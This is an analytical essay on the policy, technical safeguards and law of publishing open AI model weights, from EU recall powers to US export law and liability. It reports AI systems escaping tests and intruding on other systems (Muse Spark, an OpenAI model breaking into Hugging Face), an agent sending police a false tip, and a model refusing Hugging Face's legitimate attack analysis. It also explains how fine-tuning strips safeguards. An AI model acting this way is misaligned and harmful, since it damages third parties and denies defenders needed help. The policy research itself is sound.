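In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or later, when the land could not be restored once built on. If waiting is likely to bring useful information, losing the chance to act on it is a reason against building now, even for a person who does not mind risk.

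Suppose, for example, that releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model proves dangerous after the first period. If it does, and people can still use it, it causes 150 units of harm in the second.

| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (90%) | Second period if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 5 |
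| Wait, then publish if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host the model, withdraw it if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

A developer who considered only publishing now or never releasing the model would publish, because publishing is worth 5 and never releasing is worth 0. But waiting is worth 9, which is 4 more than publishing now, because it gives up 10 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 14 in the second. Hosting the model is worth 19 because the developer gets the early benefits and can still withdraw it.

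The ranking depends on the numbers. If the chance of danger were below about 7 per cent (one in 14), publishing now would be better than waiting. In the example, the developer is certain to discover the danger while it waits. If the chance of discovery were 50 per cent, waiting would be worth 2, which is less than publishing now. Waiting is better only if the chance of discovery is above about 71 per cent.

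Real tests may not be that reliable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer therefore gains little by delaying a release just to repeat the same tests, and learns more by using the time to try new kinds of attack or to study how people use a hosted version.

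### Delay and competition

A developer that delays a release loses income, and researchers, small companies and people defending computer systems go without the model. Some of the harm it could have prevented will happen in the meantime.

Waiting can also become pointless if another developer releases an equally dangerous model, because the 150 of harm may then occur anyway and waiting only gives up the early benefits. Something similar happened while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, which it had at first compared mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with even the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. By then, withholding gpt-oss would have kept little from a would-be attacker.

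But every developer can use this argument, including the rival. Wallace and colleagues warn, as Bengio and colleagues do, that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If five releases each raised the best open score by four points, the total rise would be 20 points, yet each developer could truthfully say it had added little.

An absolute limit on capability guards against this because it stays the same however many rivals have released their models. OpenAI checked both whether gpt-oss reached High and whether it went much further than other open models. Over a long series of releases, the absolute limit matters more than the comparison with other open models, so it is unfortunate that OpenAI keeps its limit secret. Even a published limit would bind only the developers that adopted it.

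### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer could worry less about publishing a more capable model if its safeguards survived further training. Safeguards added after the main training usually do not survive it, and people can remove them cheaply. If the developer instead filters a subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that subject rather than recover what it already knows.

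In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A program searched every document for listed terms, and in one version a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

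The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of the dangerous subjects and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Models with safeguards added after training resisted less than a tenth as much. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated articles soon undid those added safeguards, but not the effect of filtering.

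Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both supplied passages and further training. Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text from training data did not reliably get models that resisted producing it.

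The experiment also did not closely resemble real misuse. The models were small and took only text, and the researchers tested them on a fairly harmless substitute for weapons expertise. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expected the shortage of good training material to be a bigger obstacle. Another team had spent more than $200,000 producing the dataset and tests used in the experiment.

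Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filtering in O'Brien's models for less than $100 of computing. They also experimented on models that learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models noticeably worse at predictions about viruses but barely affected their other predictions. Retraining restored almost all the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

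The computing needed to restore a model rose faster than the model's size. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, 20 times as many as one of the smaller ones, and took 32 to 83 times as much computing to restore. If the trend continued, filtering would protect very large models better. But Maiwald and colleagues' experiment stopped at 3 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading open models, and most of the effect was in one family of viruses.

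Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also suppressing unwanted knowledge during the model's main training. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien's models, the cost would rise from under $100 to at most about $2,000. That might put off a curious amateur but not the attacker in OpenAI's study, who had at least $1 million to spend.

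Researchers also disagree about why filtering works. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used short test runs on O'Brien's models to argue that missing knowledge may not explain why the models resist retraining. If they are right, developers cannot infer from the removal of dangerous documents that a model will be hard to retrain.

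A filter's effect also depends on its details. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. Filtering is worth doing because it takes few resources and makes misuse harder, but the evidence does not support treating a filtered model as permanently safe.

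### Weights that expire or need permission to run

A developer might also try to keep some control by publishing weights that stop working after a set date or that it can disable remotely. An expiry date in ordinary software would achieve little, because users could alter the software or run the weights with another program. The developer would have to encrypt the weights and require the user's chip to receive authorization before decrypting them.

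The Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI discuss such designs in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing open releases. They report that encryption and key management on the chips are promising ideas that nobody has yet demonstrated at the scale of leading models. Concordia AI is a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI is Zhipu, the developer of GLM.

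Even a working lock would protect the model only until someone extracted the decrypted weights. It would also make open weights less attractive, because users would again depend on a developer who could shut the model down, much as with a hosted model, even though it ran on their own machines. The lock would have to be in place from the start, so it could not help with gpt-oss or any other model whose unlocked weights people already have.

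Some researchers are trying to confine a dangerous capability to one part of a model during training, so that the developer could remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users. So far they have shown this only in small models.

### The benefits of open weights

Open weights have large benefits, so banning all releases in order to prevent every dangerous one would be a poor rule. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims. For example, Rosati and colleagues could challenge the explanation for O'Brien's results only because O'Brien's team had published its models. Some research on how models work internally also requires direct access to the weights, which a hosted service does not provide.

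A hospital can run gpt-oss-120b without sending patients' records to another company, and the model scored nearly as well as o3 on OpenAI's own test of health conversations. Concordia AI and Z.AI say that people can also use open models without a reliable internet connection and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can inspect open models and modify them for their own systems. Open weights also spread power beyond a few companies and countries, a benefit that became clearer after all of Fable 5's users lost access because of a single government order.

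Many of these benefits do not require publishing the most capable model immediately. A researcher can often use last year's model, and a hospital needs only one that is good enough. But a security team facing attackers with newer models may need the latest, and so may researchers studying dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. A framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI gives Z.AI's 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Because Z.AI helped write the framework, the account is better evidence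 that staged release is practical than that the company's checks were strict.

The earlier example shows why staging can be worthwhile even if hosting is a poor substitute for open weights. Suppose a hosted model brings benefits of only 6 per period because users cannot run it privately or change it freely. Hosting it for both periods is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6, or 11.4. Hosting it for one period and then publishing the weights if it proves safe is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10, or 15. That is better than publishing at once (5) or waiting without any release (9).

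This again assumes that the hosted period reveals the danger. Use of a hosted model will reveal some problems, but the developer also has to simulate malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did. Concordia AI and Z.AI consider such worst-case tests necessary before any open release covered by their framework, which applies only to models close to the frontier in some dangerous field. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the methods or the tools the model can use.

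### Thresholds for publishing weights

Staging only delays the decision unless the developer has decided what result would stop the release. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three risk zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or proceed in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release.

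They would place a model in a zone by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one, because the developer of a hosted model can still monitor and block users. Society's ability to withstand the harm can change, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might become acceptable after defenders have prepared for it.

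The list is sensible, but Concordia AI and Z.AI leave the balance between the four factors to a "holistic judgment". OpenAI gave METR much the same answer about High capability. Two companies could apply the framework honestly to the same model and put it in different zones, and a company eager to publish could probably find reasons to choose the green zone. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of access, with openness depending on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Their proposal would also need an agreed standard for what counts as demonstrated safety.

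To make such judgements easier to check, Zhang suggests that the developer specify the attacker it has in mind before testing begins, by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly commit to a plan of analysis before they see the results of a trial. A developer that had done this could not respond to a worrying result by deciding that the attacker in the test was unrealistic. Outsiders could also see which attackers it had left out, such as the well-funded start-up missing from OpenAI's study.

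Zhang also notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Competition discourages each company from being the only one to withhold its weights.

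## Legal powers over published weights in the EU and the United States

Regulators in the European Union and the United States can order a company to recall, withdraw or delete an AI model. Such an order binds only the people it names, and the publisher of an open-weight model holds only one of many copies. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, argues that each rule should target whoever controls the part it regulates, much as American law sets safety standards for carmakers, tests for drivers and licences for bars. The publisher controls its own download page and a hosting platform controls the copies on its servers, but only the people who hold private copies can delete them.

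### Recall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses terms from product safety. Article 3 defines a recall as any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it after it has been made available to deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

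These definitions fit published weights badly. They cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The Act treats a set of weights as a model, which becomes part of a system only when somebody adds other components, and it does not define the recall of a model. If the Commission applies the definition for systems, it could ask for a model to be disabled, which makes more sense for a file than asking for its return. Because the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, a provider might comply by making a serious attempt, even if most copies survived.

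*Article 93*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its legal obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

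Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes recall as the most extreme of these measures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can first evaluate the model with the help of independent experts and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Providers also have the procedural rights in EU product law, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These normally include at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can act sooner in an emergency. That delay matters little for a hosted model that few people are misusing, but it gives anyone who wants a newly published model's weights enough time to download them.

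The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations on providers began to apply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. It would not have postponed Article 93.

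The European Commission applies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models to providers outside the EU, including when they supply models free of charge. The Act relaxes some duties for open models but does not exempt any of them from a recall request. A provider that publishes the weights and design details under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the usual technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

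### An order against a downloaded model

A company might publish a model under an open licence, and a million people might download it before the Commission finds a serious risk and asks the company to recall it.

The provider can delete the files from its own pages, switch off any hosted version, warn users and publish a safer model, but it may not be able to end anyone's legal right to use the old one. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable as long as users keep to its terms. A provider with no staff or income in Europe could also ignore the request from the Commission, which would then struggle to collect a fine.

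Article 93 does not cover a platform such as Hugging Face when it only stores other people's models. The Commission could ask the platform to help or turn to the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law. Under that law, a host that learns it is storing illegal content must remove it promptly or risk losing its protection from liability. A model under a recall order would probably count as illegal content, because the law defines the term broadly. The platform could then delete exact copies of the model and any derivatives whose pages list it as the original model.

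National authorities can more easily reach businesses that have built the model into their products. They can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Most established businesses would obey, because they are audited and have customers and premises to lose. But a business may not know which model its software supplier used, so someone would first have to trace the model through the supply chain.

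The EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who keeps the weights on a home computer has no duties under it. A member state could make possession a crime, as Britain has done with some tools for making child sexual abuse images, but the police would still have to find the copies.

The rules for providers mostly don't apply to people who modify the model either. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the modified model most likely to worry the Commission may have no provider it can send a request to.

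### When the company holds every copy

American regulators have made companies destroy models in cases where finding the copies was fairly easy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that Everalbum had misled users of its photo-storage app about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and any facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

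In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without parental permission. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

These companies could comply because they controlled the files. The FTC could also enforce the orders because it knew whom to question and could seek penalties if a sworn statement was false. But the Everalbum order did not bind the businesses to which the company had sold facial-recognition technology. In a 2023 settlement, the FTC went further, requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete images and algorithms as well. That was feasible because Rite Aid knew who its suppliers were.

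The FTC's orders also had a different purpose, which was to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had. The orders could achieve this even if a competitor sold equally good facial recognition, but an order against a dangerous capability achieves little if other people can still use that capability. If Everalbum had published its weights, the same order would have deprived the company of its model without making anyone safer from misuse.

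### The Kimi K3 dispute

In July 2026 American officials had to decide what to do about a powerful open model from a company outside their jurisdiction. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July as a hosted service. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its terms let anyone copy, alter and distribute it.

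The American government objected before the weights were released. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot denied the distillation, and there was little published evidence for it. For those 11 days the weights were still on servers Moonshot controlled, so the company could have cancelled the release. No American agency could force it to do so, though the Chinese government could have. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote on 24 July that Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, which might cover open-weight models.

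Officials in Washington were weighing several measures, including the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export controlled goods and technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that officials also considered making hosts liable for the models they offer.

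| Measure | Who would have to comply | Likely effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | Companies that export American technology to Moonshot | None directly |
| Sanctions or an emergency order against dealings in Chinese models | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Lawful businesses would stop using them, while holders abroad could carry on |
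| Liability for hosts | Hosting platforms and possibly cloud companies | Copies would disappear from large American services but not from private disks |
| A ban on use in government systems | Federal agencies | Agencies would remove their own copies |
| Disclosure requirements | Companies that use Chinese models | None, though some customers might object |

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would be an awkward way to restrict the use of its published weights. The list restricts what Americans send to a foreign firm, and a person who downloads a public file sends Moonshot almost nothing. Just Security calls export controls on imports a "puzzling idea". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), by contrast, describes a listing as effectively stopping American companies from using the firm's models without a licence. A listing might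 deter cautious companies regardless of how their lawyers interpreted it.

On 22 July the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, the letter cites a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The signatories argued that a ban would raise American startups' costs while foreign competitors kept access to every model. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. Sharma describes a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others, which may be the same letter with more signatures or a separate one.

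Many of the signatories had money at stake. Startups want cheap models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon rents out those chips. Anthropic, which did not sign, had an opposing interest because Kimi K3 competed with its products, but it did not ask for a blanket ban either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

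No ban on downloading, using or hosting Kimi K3 appears to have taken effect by early December. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the administration exempted American open-weight models from its new safety review, which was supposed to be voluntary. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule may make Moonshot's next model harder to train, but it does not affect anyone who already has the files for Kimi K3.

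The August exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Officials can have a hosted model switched off if they discover a danger after release, as they did with Fable 5 in June, so early review matters most for models they cannot switch off. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During security testing, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for publication to exempt it from the same tests.

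### Hosting and cloud companies as points of control

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to outlaw any model that fails government safety tests. He argues that a ban could be enforced because people who want the weights need a platform such as Hugging Face, or servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. People could still find a banned model, as they can find stolen credit cards, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

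The size of Kimi K3 supports his argument, because almost any enthusiast can keep a copy but few can run it without a cloud company. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk. Running the model takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $4 an hour per chip, renting them costs $72 an hour, or about $52,000 for 30 days.

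A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 knows it is running the model and can stop the same day. It knows much less about what customers run when they rent bare machines and load their own files. The company could search for the hashes of banned files, but a customer can defeat the search by encrypting the weights. It could also ask anyone renting many chips to prove their identity and explain their purpose, but this would inconvenience many more people than it would deter.

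A refused customer could also go abroad. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud division had made Kimi K3 work on its own chips and that another platform had made it work on Huawei's, so neither needs Nvidia hardware to run the model. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the main gap and proposes cooperation with China, noting that the two countries already work together against child-abuse networks and scam centres. Cooperation would be easier against a model that helps people make pathogens, which threatens both countries, than against one that mainly threatens American software.

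Misusers would not always have to go through these companies, contrary to what MacCarthy suggests. After the LLaMA leak, people shared the weights over BitTorrent, and smaller models run on a laptop. MacCarthy compares a ban to gun control, which has reduced deaths in many countries even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison works for casual misuse but less well for a determined group, because seizing one copy of a file does not reduce the supply the way seizing a gun does.

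Bans also affect people with good reasons to use a model. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects that an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. Bans can also deprive defenders of models they need, as an incident in 2026 shows. A frontier model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Just Security, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but it refused because its safeguards treated the questions as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines to do the analysis.

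A ban limited to models that fail a test would spare many such users, but perhaps not those in cybersecurity. A model that can understand an intrusion well enough to repel it may also be able to carry one out, so it might fail the test. Regulators could let vetted security teams keep a banned model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but a small hospital or charity under attack might not have been vetted.

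Another objection is that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, but this reply is weak because a host can cut off customers who try. A better answer is to test the open model after malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This doesn't require the developer's permission once the weights are public. Just Security reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already carried out a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

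R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether blocking one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For Kimi K3, blocking one provider would mostly determine who can use the model easily. The resulting delay can still be useful if defenders need a few months to prepare, but officials would have to weigh it against the number of lawful users who lose the model.

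### Export controls on a public file

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule on remote access to chips targets one, because anyone training a large model needs thousands of chips for months, and the chips' owner can cut off access at any time.

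Export law gives the government much less power over a file once it is public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model that was already "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The exemption reflects a general principle of American export law that is sensible for textbooks and research papers but has an odd result for AI, since a company could have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one partner abroad, but not if it had already published them.

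In June 2026 the government used export law against models whose weights had never left their developer's control. Its directive to Anthropic was a letter saying that the company needed a licence to give foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply. The legal basis for the directive was therefore uncertain, though models of this kind were the easiest for the government to withdraw. Export law largely did not cover published weights, which the government could not withdraw.

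Commentators discussed two other routes for Chinese models, and both have legal problems. The president can restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" such as books and films from that power. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exclusion to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Moonshot's American users could make the same argument about weights, though a judge might decide that a file for running software is not informational material.

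Just Security suggests that an American company take a complaint about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing goods. That would at least require evidence of the theft. But in a 2015 case about digital models of teeth, a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet. Unless Congress changes the law, the commission could probably block a shipment of disks containing Kimi K3 but not a download.

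### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. If publishing weights counts as speech, a licensing system for open models would be hard to defend. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, argued in comments to NTIA that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. CDT also signed a joint letter on the benefits of open models (CDT 2024).

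The argument goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department refused permission under its export rules, and Bernstein sued. A federal appeals court ruled that the program's source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. Other courts still adopted similar reasoning.

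Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases do not cover weights. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and say what they mean. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein accepts that researchers can learn about a model by analysing its weights with other software, but does not think this changes the weights' main purpose. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that taking a padlock apart is an excellent way to learn how it works, but that this does not make every padlock speech.

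This argument is persuasive about the file itself, but Rozenshtein makes an exception that matters for Kimi K3. A restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model to create or receive speech. He considers this unlikely in most cases because people can use models through the cloud without having the weights. That reasoning fails if the government also forbids cloud companies to run the model. A ban that covers hosts would reduce ordinary use more than a ban on downloads alone, which would also make it more open to constitutional challenge.

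Even if weights are speech, the government could sometimes restrict them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any message. By then the program had already spread to many other websites. A government defending a ban on published weights could rely on this case, but it would still have to show that the ban served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. This would be harder to show if anyone could get the same model from a foreign website.

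In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system even so. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A similar system for AI would need published standards and an independent judge. The June directive to Anthropic had neither, since it was a secret letter that took effect at once.

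Such protections take time, and a regulator has that time only if the developer must wait for a decision before publishing. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model. If a court had taken two weeks to approve a ban, people around the world would already have had the weights by the time it ruled.

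## Liability law and harm too large to compensate

Unlike an order to withdraw a model, liability does not depend on finding the copies. A court can make a developer pay for the harm its model has done even if thousands of people still have the weights. The payment compensates the victims, and the prospect of paying gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. Compensation and deterrence both work fairly well for harm from a faulty toaster, but they can fail for the worst harms an AI model might cause.

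### Four ways liability can fail

The damages may exceed the value of everything the company owns. Victims may be unable to tell which model caused the harm, or who made it. A catastrophe might kill the people who would have sued, or destroy the courts. And money cannot compensate for some losses, such as a death.

| Problem | Are victims compensated? | Is the company deterred? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm exceeds the company's assets | Partly | Only up to what it owns |
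| Nobody can trace the harm | No | Only as far as it fears discovery |
| No victims or courts survive | No | No |
| Money cannot restore the loss | Not fully | Yes, if damages are high enough |

Damages for a death can still deter, because a company that expects to pay millions of dollars per death will spend money to prevent deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, damages for a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, which no company could pay.

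Tracing harm to a model is hard even when a company runs the model itself. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own model had broken into Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently found out months later, when it searched its logs, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such logs to search.

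Courts have sometimes compensated victims who could not identify the maker of the product that harmed them. In a 1980 case in California, women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, could not tell which company had made the pills. The state's highest court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. People harmed by PFAS can face a similar difficulty. But the DES makers all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do, and nobody knows how many copies of each are in use.

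Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had long treated a defendant who cannot pay and one who cannot be found as the same problem. The two call for different remedies. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm, a court could in theory restore the deterrent by awarding four times the damages in the cases that reach it, but the larger award would have no effect on a company that is already bankrupt.

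### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all that it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since they would lose everything either way. For a company with no insurance:

expected liability = chance of an accident × harm or assets, whichever is smaller

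Suppose an AI company has $10 billion and releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $200 million precaution would halve the risk.

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $200 million | $200 million |
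| Net result | gain of $300 million | loss of $195 million |

The precaution is clearly worthwhile, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. The saving would cover the cost only if the company had at least $400 billion to lose. A few technology companies are worth more than that, but a large company can sometimes limit its exposure by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

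Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release the model at all. If the release would earn $300 million, the company gains even after subtracting $10 million in expected liability, while the expected loss to society is $1 billion. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The result depends partly on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking enough care removes its liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. In the example, the most the company would spend on the precaution rises from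 $5 million to $10 million, still far below $200 million. A negligence rule also doesn't stop a careful company from releasing a model whose remaining risk outweighs its benefits.

Makers of physical products can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Takata, which made airbags, went bankrupt in 2017, and some of its victims now claim from a compensation fund. But the carmakers that had installed its airbags had far more money and still had to replace them. Shavell lists this kind of shared responsibility as a possible remedy, provided the richer party can influence the one creating the risk. He also considers safety regulation and criminal penalties, since the threat of prison does not depend on what a company owns.

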